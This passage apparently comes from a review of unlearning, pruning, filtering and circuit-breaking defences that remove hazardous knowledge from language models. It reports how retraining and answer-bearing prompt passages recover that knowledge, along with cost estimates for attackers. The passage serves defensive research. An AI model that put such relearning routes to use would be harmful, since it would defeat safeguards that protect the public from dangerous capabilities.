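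A harder test used invented authors and had a proper control, a model that had never seen them. The researchers retrained models with a billion weights on text from both the forget set and the retain set, then scored how much of the forgotten text they could extract. Retraining raised the score from 0.11 to 0.74 after RMU, but only from 0.06 to 0.10 after forget-retain pruning, compared with 0.07 for the control. Pruning came close to erasing the text, but the model's general usefulness fell from about 0.60, the control's level, to 0.38. A gentler setting preserved more usefulness but let more of the text return.

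### Knowledge from outside the weights

Even a model with no knowledge of a subject can use information about it in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models whose reserved weights have been deleted.

Circuit breaking did better here, because it disrupts how a model handles the subject as well as what it remembers. Using it with filtering gave the best protection in most of the tests. But none of the models O'Brien and colleagues tested, even those with both defences, withstood retraining combined with a passage in the prompt.

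This matters more if the model can explain the passage or combine it with other information than if it only repeats the passage, which anyone who finds it can read. A multiple-choice test hardly measures whether the model can explain the passage or combine it with other information.

Relearning from new material is also always possible. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* proves that unlearning can delay relearning only for a limited time in a simplified training problem, where the error has a single lowest point. Language models don't meet that condition, but nothing suggests that unlearning could delay their relearning indefinitely.

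The practical question is how much money and training material relearning takes. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they cover only relatively harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. But nobody knows how much material an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. Larger models may need relatively less. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the text needed to relearn medicine fell as a share of the original training as models grew, in both filtered and unlearned models.
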